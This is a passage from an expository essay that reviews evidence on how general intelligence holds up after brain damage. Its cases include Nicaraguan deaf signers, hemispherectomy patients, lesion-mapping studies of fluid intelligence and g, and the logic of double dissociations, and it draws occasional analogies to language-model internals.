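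Deaf people in Nicaragua were a more extreme case. Before the 1970s, they had little contact with one another. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* describes a school in Managua that brought them together. It opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and had 125 by 1981 and 251 by 1983. Nobody there could teach an existing sign language, so the children made up their own, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language. Researchers call these first pupils the first cohort. Later cohorts learned a richer language from them.

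Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas gave false-belief tests to signers from both groups. Many in the first cohort failed as adults, despite a lifetime of dealing with other people, while the younger signers did better. Over the next two years, some first-cohort signers acquired more signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and their understanding of false beliefs improved, so the ability had evidently only been delayed.

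First-cohort signers had trouble predicting what a mistaken person would do, but they still had some understanding of other minds. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* reports that they moved easily between characters' viewpoints when they told a story, and included as many viewpoints as the second cohort did.

Some deaf Nicaraguans never joined this community and communicate through gestures developed at home. They are known as homesigners. Their relatives use the gestures with them but not with each other. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* concludes that adult homesigners did not learn to understand false beliefs merely by watching people interact. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues reported that adult homesigners also had trouble with exact numbers. Although they had jobs and handled money, they could not reliably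 match a set of more than three objects with another set of the same size.

Varley's patients calculated with three-digit numbers, although they too had almost no way of using language. The difference is that they had learned to count and calculate while they could still use it. People may therefore need language to learn exact calculation, even if they can later calculate without it. Varley and colleagues accepted that number words may be important to children learning about numbers. Researchers have likewise found limits on exact calculation in some Amazonian cultures whose languages have few number words.

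There is a similar contrast in understanding false beliefs. Varley and Siegal's patient understood them after losing grammar as an adult, whereas the homesigners and many first-cohort signers did not. But both contrasts rest on separate studies of very different people. Deaf children without early language may also miss schooling and ordinary conversation, and the effects of each are difficult to separate. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (2025) describes a study of young adults in which even those who had signed from birth did no better than other deaf participants on difficult tests of this kind of understanding. This would suggest that early language is not the whole explanation. But the study included few native signers, its tests probably depended on written language, and its analysis included people who had failed the questions meant to check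 that they were following the story.

### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy in children by removing or disconnecting a whole cerebral hemisphere, an operation called hemispherectomy. *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults* (Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports on six adults who had the operation as children. The scores below come from intelligence tests on which the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

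| Person | Hemisphere removed | Age at surgery | Verbal score | Perceptual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS1 | Right | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| HS2 | Left | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| HS3 | Left | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| HS4 | Right | 11 years | 118 | 86 |
| HS5 | Right | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| HS6 | Right | 3 months | 91 | 72 |

The average verbal score is about 106, slightly above that of the general population. It is almost the same whichever hemisphere is missing, at 105 for the two people who lost the left and 106 for the four who lost the right. The perceptual scores, which reflect skills such as arranging shapes, average only 85, and all six people did worse on these than on the verbal tests. The operation may therefore have impaired their perceptual skills, which a single intelligence score would partly hide. Hemispherectomy also commonly causes weakness on one side of the body and blindness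 in half of the visual field.

These outcomes are unusually good because Kliemann and colleagues deliberately chose high-functioning patients. Results vary widely with the cause of the epilepsy, which hemisphere was operated on and the age at surgery. These six cases show what one hemisphere can do, but not how often outcomes are this good.

The researchers scanned the participants at rest and looked for seven networks that normally extend across both hemispheres. All seven were present in the remaining hemisphere. Regions within each network were as closely coordinated as in healthy people, but coordination between networks was stronger. In four of the six people, it was stronger than in 95% of 1,482 healthy adults.

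The extra coupling could mean that the networks had learned to share work, or it could be a sign of difficulty. The two people with the most unusual coupling, HS1 and HS6, had the lowest perceptual scores, and Kliemann and colleagues suggest that better recovery may go with more typical connections. They rightly draw no firm conclusion from six people.

Normal-looking networks do not prove normal thinking either. In a related operation, surgeons leave the diseased hemisphere in the skull but cut its connections to the rest of the brain. The conference report *Intrinsic resting state functional connectivity in the isolated and connected hemisphere* found the familiar networks still recognisable in the isolated half, though coordination within them was weaker. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result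 for one of these networks. Since the isolated half can no longer guide speech or action, the test scores are much better evidence of preserved intelligence than the scans.

Adults have less opportunity to reorganise, but some can still function well after losing the use of most of a hemisphere. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons disconnected most of one hemisphere following a massive stroke. His remaining hemisphere also showed increased coupling between all seven networks. One man's recovery cannot establish what most adults would retain.

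### Born without language regions

A woman known as EG learned at 25, from a scan during treatment for depression, that she had no left temporal lobe. She had probably lacked it since birth. That lobe normally contains much of the language network, and some doctors told her she should have the vocabulary of a ten-year-old. But she had a graduate degree and had learned Russian well enough to dream in it.

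Tuckute, Paunov and colleagues (2022), in *Frontal language areas do not emerge in the absence of temporal language areas*, tested her in her fifties. She scored 99% on a grammar test and 122 on a short intelligence test, the latter higher than about 93% of people. Her right hemisphere contained a complete language network that responded much like other people's left-hemisphere network.

EG's left frontal lobe was intact, but it did not respond to language, either then or three years later. It did respond to difficult arithmetic, so the tissue worked. Tuckute and colleagues conclude that frontal language areas cannot develop without the temporal ones. If so, the two areas are synergistic during development, because losing one stops the other from developing its usual function. EG could still use language because her other hemisphere had both areas.

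C1, a girl scanned at 14, had lost even more. A blocked artery before birth had left her without any cortex in her left hemisphere. *The cerebellum specializes for language* (2026) reports that she had weakness on her right side but no deficits in language or other mental abilities.

Goertzel and Wigmore remarked that two thirds of a human brain may be of little use. If the remark is about the quantity of tissue, EG, C1 and Kliemann's six hemispherectomy patients refute it, since C1 and the hemispherectomy patients manage with roughly half of the usual cortex. But the argument behind the remark was about having only six or seven of ten different components.

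Each hemisphere has its own areas for vision, hearing, touch and movement, and its own share of the multiple-demand network, so removing one hemisphere leaves a version of nearly every component. If a brain has ten components and the operation reduces each to 0.8, every generalised mean in the earlier table, from the arithmetic mean to the minimum, gives 0.8 for the whole. Losing a few components completely, from both sides, would be a much better test of whether the components depend on one another as Goertzel and Wigmore supposed, because the means would then give very different results.

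Language comes closest to such a loss, because in most adults it depends mainly on one hemisphere. When a large stroke destroys the language network of an adult like S.A., the right hemisphere usually cannot replace it, but EG's right hemisphere did so as she grew up. The two hemispheres are more redundant for language in an infant than in an adult, even though they contain much the same parts at both ages.

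## Brain damage and general intelligence

Few patients lose most of a brain network, as S.A. did with the language network. Most strokes, tumours and head wounds destroy a smaller area, and the effect on intelligence may be too slight to recognise in any one person. Researchers therefore compare dozens or hundreds of patients with damage in different places. If every part of the brain contributes equally to general intelligence, only the amount of damage should matter, but if general intelligence depends mainly on a few parts, patients with damage there should lose more.

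### Estimating what a patient has lost

In a lesion study of intelligence, researchers usually trace the damage on each patient's brain scan, estimate how well the patient would have scored on a test before the damage, measure how well the patient scores now, and look for a relation between the damage and the drop in score. They have to estimate the earlier score because hardly anyone takes an intelligence test before having a stroke.

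Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, used this method to distinguish between two adjacent brain networks. The multiple-demand network is active during many kinds of difficult task. Like the language network, it has regions in the frontal and parietal lobes, so damage to either network could explain why patients with frontal damage reason poorly.

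The borders of the two networks vary from person to person, so the researchers made probability maps from scans of healthy volunteers. For the multiple-demand map, 63 people memorised four or eight locations in a grid, and the researchers marked the areas that were more active in the harder version. For the language map, 220 people read sentences and lists of made-up words. The value at each point on a map is the share of volunteers who showed the response there. If a patient has lost 10 cubic centimetres of tissue in an area where 30% of volunteers showed the multiple-demand response and 10% showed the language response, the lesion counts as 3 cubic centimetres of multiple-demand damage and 1 of language damage.

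The 80 patients had all acquired their lesions as adults, at least two years before the tests. They solved timed puzzles made of shapes or sets of letters, which measure fluid intelligence. Woolgar and colleagues estimated the patients' scores before the damage from their age and a reading test, because reading ability often survives brain damage. The formula for this estimate came from 33 healthy people. If it predicts 30 points, the patient scores 24, and its typical error in healthy people is 4 points, the patient's change is (24 − 30)/4, or −1.5.

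The table gives the correlations between damage and performance. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance fell in exact proportion to the damage, and 0 would mean no such relation.

| Performance measure | Multiple-demand damage | Language damage |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence, all 80 patients | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| The same, 44 patients with frontal damage | −0.26 | −0.09 |
| The same, 46 patients with left-hemisphere damage | −0.27 | 0.15 |
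| The same, all patients, with different maps of both networks | −0.34 | 0.10 |
| Verbal fluency, 79 patients | 0.17 | −0.28 |

In the verbal fluency test, patients had one minute per letter to name as many words as they could beginning with F, then A, then S. Language damage predicted low scores on this test but not a loss of fluid intelligence, and multiple-demand damage did the reverse. Woolgar and colleagues call this a double dissociation, though it is a pattern across a group of patients rather than a contrast between two.

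The correlation of −0.30 means that multiple-demand damage explains only about 9% (0.30²) of the variation among patients in how much fluid intelligence they lost. Some of the rest comes from errors in the estimates. Even in healthy people, the formula explained only about half of the variation in puzzle scores, so some patients who seemed to have lost ability may never have been good at such puzzles. Random errors weaken correlations, so the true relation may be stronger. Woolgar and colleagues mention damage to white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, as another likely cause of the remaining variation.

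### Was language damage really harmless?

The researchers excluded people with overt aphasia or loss of part of the visual field. The remaining patients could still use language fairly well, so the result does not show what happens when someone loses language or sight. Even for milder damage, a measured correlation of 0.04 in 80 patients is compatible with a true value of about −0.18. Among the 44 patients with frontal damage, the difference between −0.26 and −0.09 could easily be due to chance.

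The reading test could also have hidden a loss. Suppose a patient would once have scored 30 on the puzzles and now scores 27. If language damage has also worsened her reading, the formula may put her earlier puzzle score at only 27, and she will seem to have lost nothing. Excluding people with overt aphasia makes this less likely but doesn't rule out milder reading problems.

The verbal fluency result has a similar weakness. Before relating fluency to brain damage, Woolgar and colleagues subtracted the part of each fluency score that could be predicted from the shape puzzles. If multiple-demand damage makes it harder to find words because it weakens problem solving in general, the subtraction removes that effect. The result shows that language damage affects fluency beyond any general loss, but it does not show that multiple-demand damage leaves ordinary fluency intact.

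Still, the main finding agrees with the earlier cases of people who could calculate or understand false beliefs despite severe aphasia. Those cases involved a few people with very large language losses, while this study involved many people with smaller ones. Because selection and methods differed, the same error is unlikely to explain both results.

### Different maps of intelligence

Other researchers have searched the whole brain without choosing two networks in advance. In the simplest version, they compare patients who have damage at each point with patients who don't. If the patients with damage score clearly lower, they mark that point on a map.

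*Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues, 2010) used this method to study g. *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function* (Barbey, Colom and colleagues, 2012) did the same with American veterans tested decades after surviving penetrating head wounds in the Vietnam War. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues, 2022) studied fluid intelligence in people with damage on one side of the brain, mostly from tumours and strokes. *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest and most recent of the four studies.

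| Study | Patients | What it measured | Where damage went with low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gläscher and colleagues | 241 | g | Parts of frontal and parietal cortex and the white matter connecting them |
| Barbey and colleagues | 182 | g | Mainly left frontal and parietal cortex and white matter |
| Cipolotti and colleagues | 227 | Fluid intelligence | Mainly the right frontal lobe |
| Sozer and colleagues | 473 | g | Mainly left white matter and the area where the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes meet |

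Cipolotti and colleagues also describe a 2020 study by Mark Bowren and colleagues, which linked g to white matter beneath the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes. This is close to the location in the 2026 study by Sozer and colleagues, but the two studies are not independent. Bowren worked on both, and the 2026 study drew its patients from the same Iowa registry as earlier work on g, adding 71 people and seven tests.

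All of these maps indicate that the location of brain damage matters, not only the amount of tissue lost. Barbey and colleagues found effects of lesion location on the veterans' test performance, but no effect of lesion size. In earlier work on the same 80 patients as the 2018 study, Woolgar and colleagues found that the size of occipital and temporal lesions did not predict loss of fluid intelligence. These results are hard to reconcile with Lashley's view that broad regions of cortex can substitute for one another. They also mean that intelligence does not decline gracefully in the simple sense of a fixed loss for each cubic centimetre of damage.

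### Why left in one study and right in another?

The studies on g used broad sets of tests. Barbey and colleagues calculated g from the Wechsler scale, a standard intelligence test that includes vocabulary, general knowledge and visual puzzles. Cipolotti and colleagues used only 12 visual puzzles from Raven's matrices. They argue that the Wechsler scale relies too much on learned knowledge to be a good measure of fluid intelligence.

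Healthy people solved an average of 8.7 of the 12 problems, compared with 7.7 for patients with left frontal damage and 6.5 for patients with right frontal damage. Patients with damage outside the frontal lobes solved about 8, which was not significantly different from the healthy group. Frontal damage made no clear difference on the four easiest problems but lowered scores on the harder ones, so the patients had not entirely lost the ability to reason about patterns.

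The right side mattered most for three problems of medium difficulty, which one can solve by seeing how a pattern progresses. The difference between left and right was much smaller on harder problems that involve adding or subtracting shapes. In an earlier study by the same group, right frontal damage impaired performance on Raven's matrices, while left frontal damage impaired it on a verbal reasoning test. Which side of the brain seems most important for intelligence may therefore depend on the kind of problem.

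That may explain part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Sozer and colleagues used roughly equal numbers of verbal and visual tests and still found that g depended mainly on the left hemisphere. They acknowledge that nearly all such tests involve some language, if only to understand the instructions, and leave the cause open.

### The dispute over the multiple-demand network

Cipolotti and colleagues also tested whether damage to the multiple-demand network explained their results. Among the patients with suitable scans, the 153 with damage to the network did not do significantly worse than the 23 without it. Knowing how much of the network was damaged did not improve predictions of the patients' scores either.

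However, Woolgar and colleagues measured this damage by estimating how much of the network a patient had lost, while Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of the lesion that lay inside the network. By the second measure, a lesion of 2 cubic centimetres wholly inside the network scores 100%, while a lesion of 40 cubic centimetres half inside it scores 50%, although the larger lesion has destroyed ten times as much of the network. The second measure could therefore miss an effect of losing more tissue. The comparison group of 23 was also small.

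When Cipolotti and colleagues examined each part of the network separately, damage to one part in the right frontal lobe predicted lower scores. The studies are thus compatible with the idea that some of the network matters for fluid intelligence. They disagree more about its parietal regions. Cipolotti and colleagues report that the correlation between network damage and fluid intelligence was −0.65 in the Woolgar team's few parietal patients, but −0.06 in their own larger parietal group. The −0.65 figure comes from so few people that the true correlation could lie almost anywhere between −0.9 and 0.

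Cipolotti and colleagues add that among the Woolgar team's 44 patients with frontal damage, the relation was no longer significant after controlling for the volume of damage outside the network. They conclude that their own results do not support the claim that the multiple-demand network is the seat of fluid intelligence, but do not rule it out.

A more general problem is that neighbouring areas are often damaged together. If one artery supplies two regions, a stroke may damage both in most patients, and a simple map will link both to the test even if only one matters for it. Jha, Teotonio and colleagues (2020), in *Metabolic lesion-deficit mapping of human cognition*, add that a lesion can disconnect regions that look undamaged on a scan. They tried to avoid both problems by scanning 159 people with epilepsy to find areas that use unusually little energy between seizures.

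Cipolotti and colleagues dealt with the first problem by building a statistical model that separates how often two brain areas are damaged together from how poorly patients with damage to both do on the test. They checked the model on six invented sets of deficits with known locations, and it identified those locations better than the standard method did. In the real patients, the model again linked poor performance mainly to damage in the right frontal lobe. The type of damage therefore does not seem to explain their result, though the choice of test still could.

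### Specific losses beneath a general one

A patient may do badly on a test for different reasons. Someone who scores poorly on a visual puzzle may have trouble with space or with reasoning in general. Sozer and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a bifactor model, which treats each test score as a sum:

test score = a × g + b × specific ability + error

The numbers a and b measure how much the test depends on each part. Two memory tests can therefore share both g and a specific memory ability, while a memory test and a spatial test share only g.

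They used 23 tests to compare this model with one that had separate abilities but no general factor. The bifactor model fitted the scores better, and its brain maps of specific abilities differed more from one another. For verbal memory, the map without a general factor included large parts of the left temporal lobe. After they separated out g, only an area in and around the inner part of that lobe remained, which fits other research on memory.

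Some of this separation comes from the method. A bifactor model makes its factors uncorrelated, so we would expect their maps to become less alike too. Sozer and colleagues checked that correcting for age or lesion size did not have the same effect, but neither correction forces the abilities to be uncorrelated the way a bifactor model does. The two individual cases they describe are easier to interpret and evidently show that brain damage can cause either a narrow loss or a broad one. Both patients had low spatial scores in the model without a general factor. One had right-hemisphere damage, average g and a specific spatial problem, while the other had left-hemisphere damage, low g and no specific spatial problem.

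### Why people's test scores correlate

Psychologists have long disagreed about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate, and the main accounts make different predictions about brain damage.

The first account comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who proposed a general factor that contributes to performance on every test. Damage to this common cause should lower all scores, while damage to a specific ability should not affect the others. Some neuroscientists identify the common cause with a single system centred on the prefrontal cortex.

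Godfrey Thomson proposed instead that each test draws on many small processes, and that scores correlate because different tests share some of them. If there are 100 independent, equally important processes and each test uses a random 50, any two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about 0.5, even though no general ability exists. Destroying ten processes at random would remove about a tenth of what each test needs. But if the processes for similar tasks lie close together in the brain, a small lesion could ruin performance on one group of tests and barely affect the rest.

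On the third account, mutualism, abilities help each other develop. A child with a good memory learns more words, and knowing more words makes it easier to remember a story. Over the years, abilities that were unrelated at first become correlated, so people who are good at one tend to be good at the others. Damage to one ability would later harm the others only if they still depended on it.

| Account | Source of the correlation | What damage to one ability should do to the others |
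|---|---|---|
| Common cause | One general factor affects every test | Nothing, unless it also damages the general factor |
| Sampling | Tests share many small processes | Lower them as far as they share the lost processes |
| Mutualism | Abilities help each other develop | Lower them if they still need help from the damaged one |

The general factor in the bifactor model doesn't show whether intelligence is synergistic, modular or redundant, because all three architectures can produce positive correlations. Lesions are useful because they let us study changes within one person rather than differences between people.

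### Local losses and what follows from them

Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, argue that damage to a small area of cortex causes local losses, not a decline in every ability. They therefore reject mutualism, one type of sampling model, and investment models (in which people use their problem-solving ability to acquire knowledge), because in these accounts damage to one ability should spread to the others. They think the evidence best fits a bifactor model and a version of Thomson's sampling account. Their test does not rule out models that arrange abilities in a hierarchy under a general factor.

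This reasoning works well against the view that adult abilities constantly depend on one another, but less well against mutualism as an account of development. Two friends may become good chess players by practising together, but if one stops playing, the other doesn't suddenly get worse. In the same way, language may help a child learn to calculate without being necessary for calculation in adulthood, as the Nicaraguan homesigners and the men with severe aphasia seem to suggest. Investment models can be defended in the same way, because someone who used reasoning to learn history may keep that knowledge after losing some of that reasoning ability.

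Even if abilities do still support each other, the effect of losing one could be small. Suppose that each of ten abilities has a level of 10, with 7 points of its own and 3 from the other nine together, in equal shares. If one disappears, the rest lose its direct help and then a little more, because all of them are now slightly weaker. They settle at

7/(1 − 8 × 0.3/9) ≈ 9.5

The remaining abilities have fallen by less than 5%. A researcher comparing patients who differ in age, education and injury could easily miss so small a loss and conclude that the damage was purely local. If there were only two abilities, and each drew 3 of its 10 points from the other, losing one would reduce the other to 7. The absence of a large general decline is therefore stronger evidence against strong dependence on any single ability than against weak dependence on many.

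The studies of g found places where damage goes with poorer performance across a wide range of tests, so "local" also cannot mean that a lesion always affects just one ability. A bifactor model can accommodate both narrow and broad losses if some lesions affect the general factor and others affect only specific abilities. But this makes the model harder to refute, because its defenders can decide whether a lesion affected the general factor after seeing how broad the loss was. To test the model properly, researchers would have to use the locations of new patients' lesions to predict which patients will have a broad loss.

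### When deficits come in clusters

Maurizio Corbetta and colleagues reported in 2015 that strokes more often produce one of a few common combinations of deficits than a syndrome specific to the damaged area. Neurologists had traditionally taught that damage to each specialised area produces its own syndrome. Abilities that share mental operations tend to be impaired together, and a local stroke can disturb coordination among regions far from the damage.

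These clusters are broader than a purely local loss but narrower than a decline in every ability. They are consistent with Protzko and Colom's claim that small cortical lesions spare many abilities, but they are evidence against the view that each ability is an isolated module. Thomson's account can explain the clusters if the tests within each one share many processes, and a bifactor model can explain them if each specific ability contributes to several tests.

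Deficits can also cluster without any shared process, if a stroke damages two independent areas with the same blood supply or cuts two bundles of fibres that run side by side. Many strokes cause damage beneath the cortex, where such bundles lie close together, while Protzko and Colom's claim is about damage to the cortex. The two lines of research may therefore conflict partly because they concern different injuries.

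Comparing patients whose brain damage has different causes would be one way to tell shared processes from shared anatomy. Tumours, head wounds and strokes damage areas with different borders. If two abilities decline together after all three, they are more likely to share a process than if they decline together only after strokes.

### Damage to hubs

Damage to some regions, called hubs, may have broad effects because these regions have unusually many or important connections. The simulated attacks described earlier deleted hubs from a map of the brain, but studies of patients can show what happens when someone loses a real one.

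In 2012, Gratton and colleagues reported that damage at certain critical locations disrupted the modular organisation of the whole brain, meaning its division into groups of closely coordinated regions. In 2014, Warren and colleagues reported that a damaged region's place in the network predicted how patients did on neuropsychological tests. These results suggest that two lesions of the same size can have very different effects depending on what the lost tissue connected.

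Later research on stroke has produced similar findings. *Hub overload and failure as a final common pathway* reviews studies in which damage to hubs was associated with worse movement, poorer recovery and a higher risk of dementia. But evidence on cognitive recovery is still limited. *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence* describes a study of 75 stroke patients in which those with less damage to hubs had better mental function a year later. The estimates were so uncertain that the effect could have been close to zero. The study also recruited only patients who already had cognitive problems, so it could not show how many people had hub damage without such problems.

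Hubs may also differ in what they do. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Brain hubs in lesion models*, used the location of cortical damage in 96 patients to predict how activity across each patient's brain had changed. They found two types of hub. Damage to one type was associated with a more integrated network, while damage to the other changed the network in a different direction. Counting damaged hubs could therefore hide opposite effects. A change in brain activity also doesn't necessarily mean a loss of intelligence, as the people with one hemisphere show.

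Hubs can be defined by a structural network, which consists of the physical fibres between regions, or by a functional network, which consists of regions whose activity rises and falls together. In 2021 Reber and colleagues found that damage to structural hubs predicted cognitive impairment better than damage to functional hubs. *Rethinking the neuropsychology of g*, a conference abstract, likewise concludes that structural networks matter for g and plays down functional ones. These results fit most of the maps of g, in which white matter is also important. Cutting a fibre bundle can stop several healthy regions from working together.

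### A general core with specialised surroundings

One architecture would explain much of this evidence. The brain could have a general core that many tasks need, surrounded by specialised parts that do separate work. A simple version would be

performance on a task = level of the core × level of the specialised part

Lowering the core to 0.8 cuts performance on every task by a fifth, while lowering the part for language to 0.8 worsens performance only on tasks that need language. The dependence is mainly one-way, as it is between a super weight and the rest of a language model. Such a brain is synergistic between the core and each specialised part, and modular among the specialised parts.

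The separate effects of multiple-demand and language damage in Woolgar's study fit this description, as do the two patients with low spatial scores, one with a specific loss and one with a general loss. The clusters after stroke fit less neatly, since they involve more than one ability but not all. Explaining them would require either specialised parts that share some of their processes or lesions that damage several parts at once.

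The location of the core is much less certain. It could be the multiple-demand network, a mainly right frontal system, or the white matter that joins frontal, temporal and parietal regions. These possibilities overlap, and the core may not be a single region. If general intelligence depends on many regions exchanging information, the maps may show only where lesions disrupt the most communication. Gläscher and colleagues similarly suggest that general intelligence draws on the connections between regions for language, spatial processing, working memory and control.

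Partial damage to the core, whatever it is, does not make general intelligence collapse. Patients with right frontal damage solved about three quarters as many of the matrix problems as healthy people did, a far smaller decline than the one that follows the loss of a super weight. This is not necessarily graceful degradation, because the patients had damage on only one side of the brain and the multiple-demand network extends across both. The undamaged side may have supported much of their remaining ability.

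Researchers could help settle this by applying the pairwise removal test to matching regions on the left and right. A positive result would suggest that each side had been backing up the other. Sozer and colleagues had 82 patients with damage on both sides, so existing records may allow a first attempt if enough of those patients have lesions in matching places.

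## What human impairment can and cannot show

S.O., one of the three men with severe aphasia, could no longer work out from a sentence who had done what, but he could still subtract. Even one person who reasons well without some ability is enough to prove that the ability is not necessary for that reasoning at that time.

The claim that general intelligence survives the loss of language is broader than this finding. It covers every kind of reasoning, at every age, after a complete loss and in most people, and S.O.'s subtractions cannot establish any of that.

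### Needed for learning but not for use

People could need language to learn arithmetic but not to do it once they have learned it, as the contrast between S.O. and the Nicaraguan homesigners suggested.

An impairment can show that an ability is unnecessary for learning a skill only if the person learned the skill without that ability. People blind from birth learn to reason and speak, so sight is not necessary for learning those skills. There is much less evidence about whether language is necessary, because almost nobody grows up without any language.

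Tests of old skills can also miss a lost ability to learn new ones. A retired accountant with aphasia may still be able to do long division because she practised it for forty years. To find out whether she can still learn without language, researchers would have to teach her something unfamiliar, such as arithmetic in base eight, and compare her progress with that of healthy people her age.

### How much is missing

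Blindness doesn't remove the cortex that would have served sight, and in people born blind, some of it helps with reading Braille. Their ability to reason well therefore shows that a mind can do without input from the eyes, but not that it could do without the visual cortex.

Most brain damage is also incomplete. S.O., for example, kept some of his knowledge of grammar. Even a small remnant could matter a great deal. If the brain combined its components by the geometric mean, a patient with 1% of an ability left could still do fairly well, while one who had lost it completely could do nothing.

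### Who gets tested, and on what

Suppose 100 people have the same kind of stroke. Forty can still reason and follow the instructions for a test, while the other sixty can do neither. A study that requires participants to follow instructions will include only the forty and find that they all reason well, and a careless reader will conclude that this stroke spares reasoning. Real studies often have such requirements. For example, Woolgar and colleagues excluded people with overt aphasia.

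A single patient still provides proof despite selection, but selection makes a group of successful patients a poor guide to what usually happens. The effects of the same condition also vary widely, partly because patients differ in age, education and earlier health (Fellows, 2012, *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*). A man who had always found arithmetic hard might have lost the ability after the same illness that spared it in S.O., the former professor.

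A blind person will fail a printed test because she can't see it, so the examiner reads the questions aloud. Someone with aphasia may not understand spoken questions, so the examiner uses pictures. These changes are fair, but they can remove the problems for which the missing ability would have been useful. A patient who puts four pictures of a burglary in the right order shows that he understands the sequence of events, but not that he could compare two witnesses' statements and notice that one of them is lying, a task that is hard to turn into pictures.

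Giving both versions to healthy people would help a little. If they find the picture version much easier, a patient's good score on it means less. But equal difficulty would not prove that the two versions test the same kind of reasoning.

### Help from tools and other people

Some of what looks like a person's resilience comes from outside that person. A blind lawyer can read a contract in Braille because someone invented Braille and a person or machine converted the text. Colleagues may describe a photograph to her in court. She reasons without sight, but she uses information that other people got by seeing. Her success doesn't show that a society where nobody had ever been able to see could have produced the same contract, court or lawyer.

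Sign language is a complete language, so a deaf person who has signed since infancy has language even if she does not speak. Her reasoning is evidence about whether thought needs hearing or speech, but not about whether it needs language.

Researchers can sometimes measure how much an aid contributes by testing a person with and without it, but they cannot remove what that person has already learned by using it.

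### The logic of double dissociation

Neuropsychologists often want to know whether two abilities depend on separate parts of the mind. A single patient who has lost one ability but kept the other is weak evidence that they do. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who can walk but not run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it.

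Karl Lashley reported in 1930 that rats had serious trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of their cortex, wherever the damage was, but could still run a simpler maze after losing up to 50%. A rat that had lost 30% would therefore struggle with the complex maze but still run the simpler one, even if both depended on the whole cortex.

In 1955 the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a better test. Suppose a patient with brain damage can tell objects apart by touch but not by sight. The visual task may just be harder. But if a second patient, with damage to a different part of the brain, has the opposite problem, difficulty can't explain both cases. Teuber called this pattern a double dissociation.

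In a well-known example from reading, a patient called KT could read every regular word and every invented word in a test, but only 47% of irregular words, which break the usual spelling rules, such as "pint" (Bullinaria, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, 2005). Another patient, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists concluded that readers have two routes, one that looks up familiar words and one that applies spelling rules. On this account, KT had lost the first route and WB the second.

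Some apparent double dissociations need only one damaged system. Consider two invented patients:

| Patient | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild damage | 80% | 60% |
| Severe damage | 20% | 40% |

One patient does better at task 1 than at task 2, and the other does the reverse. Both tasks could still draw on a single resource if task 1 suffers more as that resource runs out, which Bullinaria calls a resource artefact. Comparing the two patients on each task can rule this out. If more damage never helps, the patient with more of the resource left must do at least as well as the other on both tasks, as the mildly damaged patient does here. One shared resource therefore cannot explain a pair in which each patient does better than the other on one of the tasks. KT and WB appear to be such a pair, since KT was far better at reading invented words and WB was probably better at reading irregular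 ones.

Even then, inferring two separate parts from two patients relies on further assumptions. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), lists three that neuropsychologists commonly make: that the mind consists of somewhat independent components, that damage can remove components but not add new ones, and that all healthy people have the same components. Critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

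### Farah's objection

Damage to one part of a patient's brain may also change how the other parts work. In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, Farah (1994) called the assumption that undamaged components work exactly as before "locality". She argued that it is probably false in general, because different parts of the brain constantly influence one another.

She discussed patients who have lost knowledge of living things in particular, patients who have trouble moving their attention away from something they see, and patients who cannot consciously recognise faces. She argued that in each case, dropping the assumption leads to a more plausible account of the healthy mind.

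Brain damage could leave a man able to describe a hammer but not a goat even if no part of his brain were reserved for knowledge of living things. People may know animals mainly by their appearance and tools mainly by their use. If so, damage to his knowledge of appearance would remove much of what he knew about goats, and so little might remain that he could not recall even that. He would then seem to have lost everything he knew about animals, which could be mistaken for the loss of a separate store of knowledge about living things.

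The Hydra effect in language models is a clear example of what worried Farah. When one layer is disabled, later layers partly compensate, so anyone who assumed that they were working as usual would underestimate what the disabled layer normally contributes.

Farah still accepted brain damage as evidence, but wanted researchers to interpret it with models in which processing is gradual, spread over many units and interactive. Some of her critics agreed only in part. *Local representations without the locality assumption* (1994) argued that many neuropsychologists had already dropped the locality assumption, and that doing so does not require spreading each piece of knowledge over many units. Goel, Nichelli and Grafman's *What is the locality assumption and how is it violated?* (1997) questioned whether and how Farah's own computer models violated the assumption.

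### A network that misreads words

In 1991, Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice showed how misleading the symptoms of damage can be. They wanted to explain deep dyslexia, a disorder caused by brain damage in which a person may read "river" as "ocean". Most people who make such errors of meaning also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". If separate parts of the brain handled the look and the meaning of words, it would be odd for nearly every patient to have damage to both.

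The network described in *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) learned 40 short words from five categories, such as animals, foods and body parts. Its 28 input units represented letters and their positions. These fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back.

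The clean-up units let the network correct itself. When it reads "cat", the letters produce a rough pattern of meaning, which the signals going round the loop gradually turn into the exact one. Each word's meaning is like a hollow in a landscape, and the rough pattern is like a marble that rolls into the nearest hollow. Researchers call these hollows attractors.

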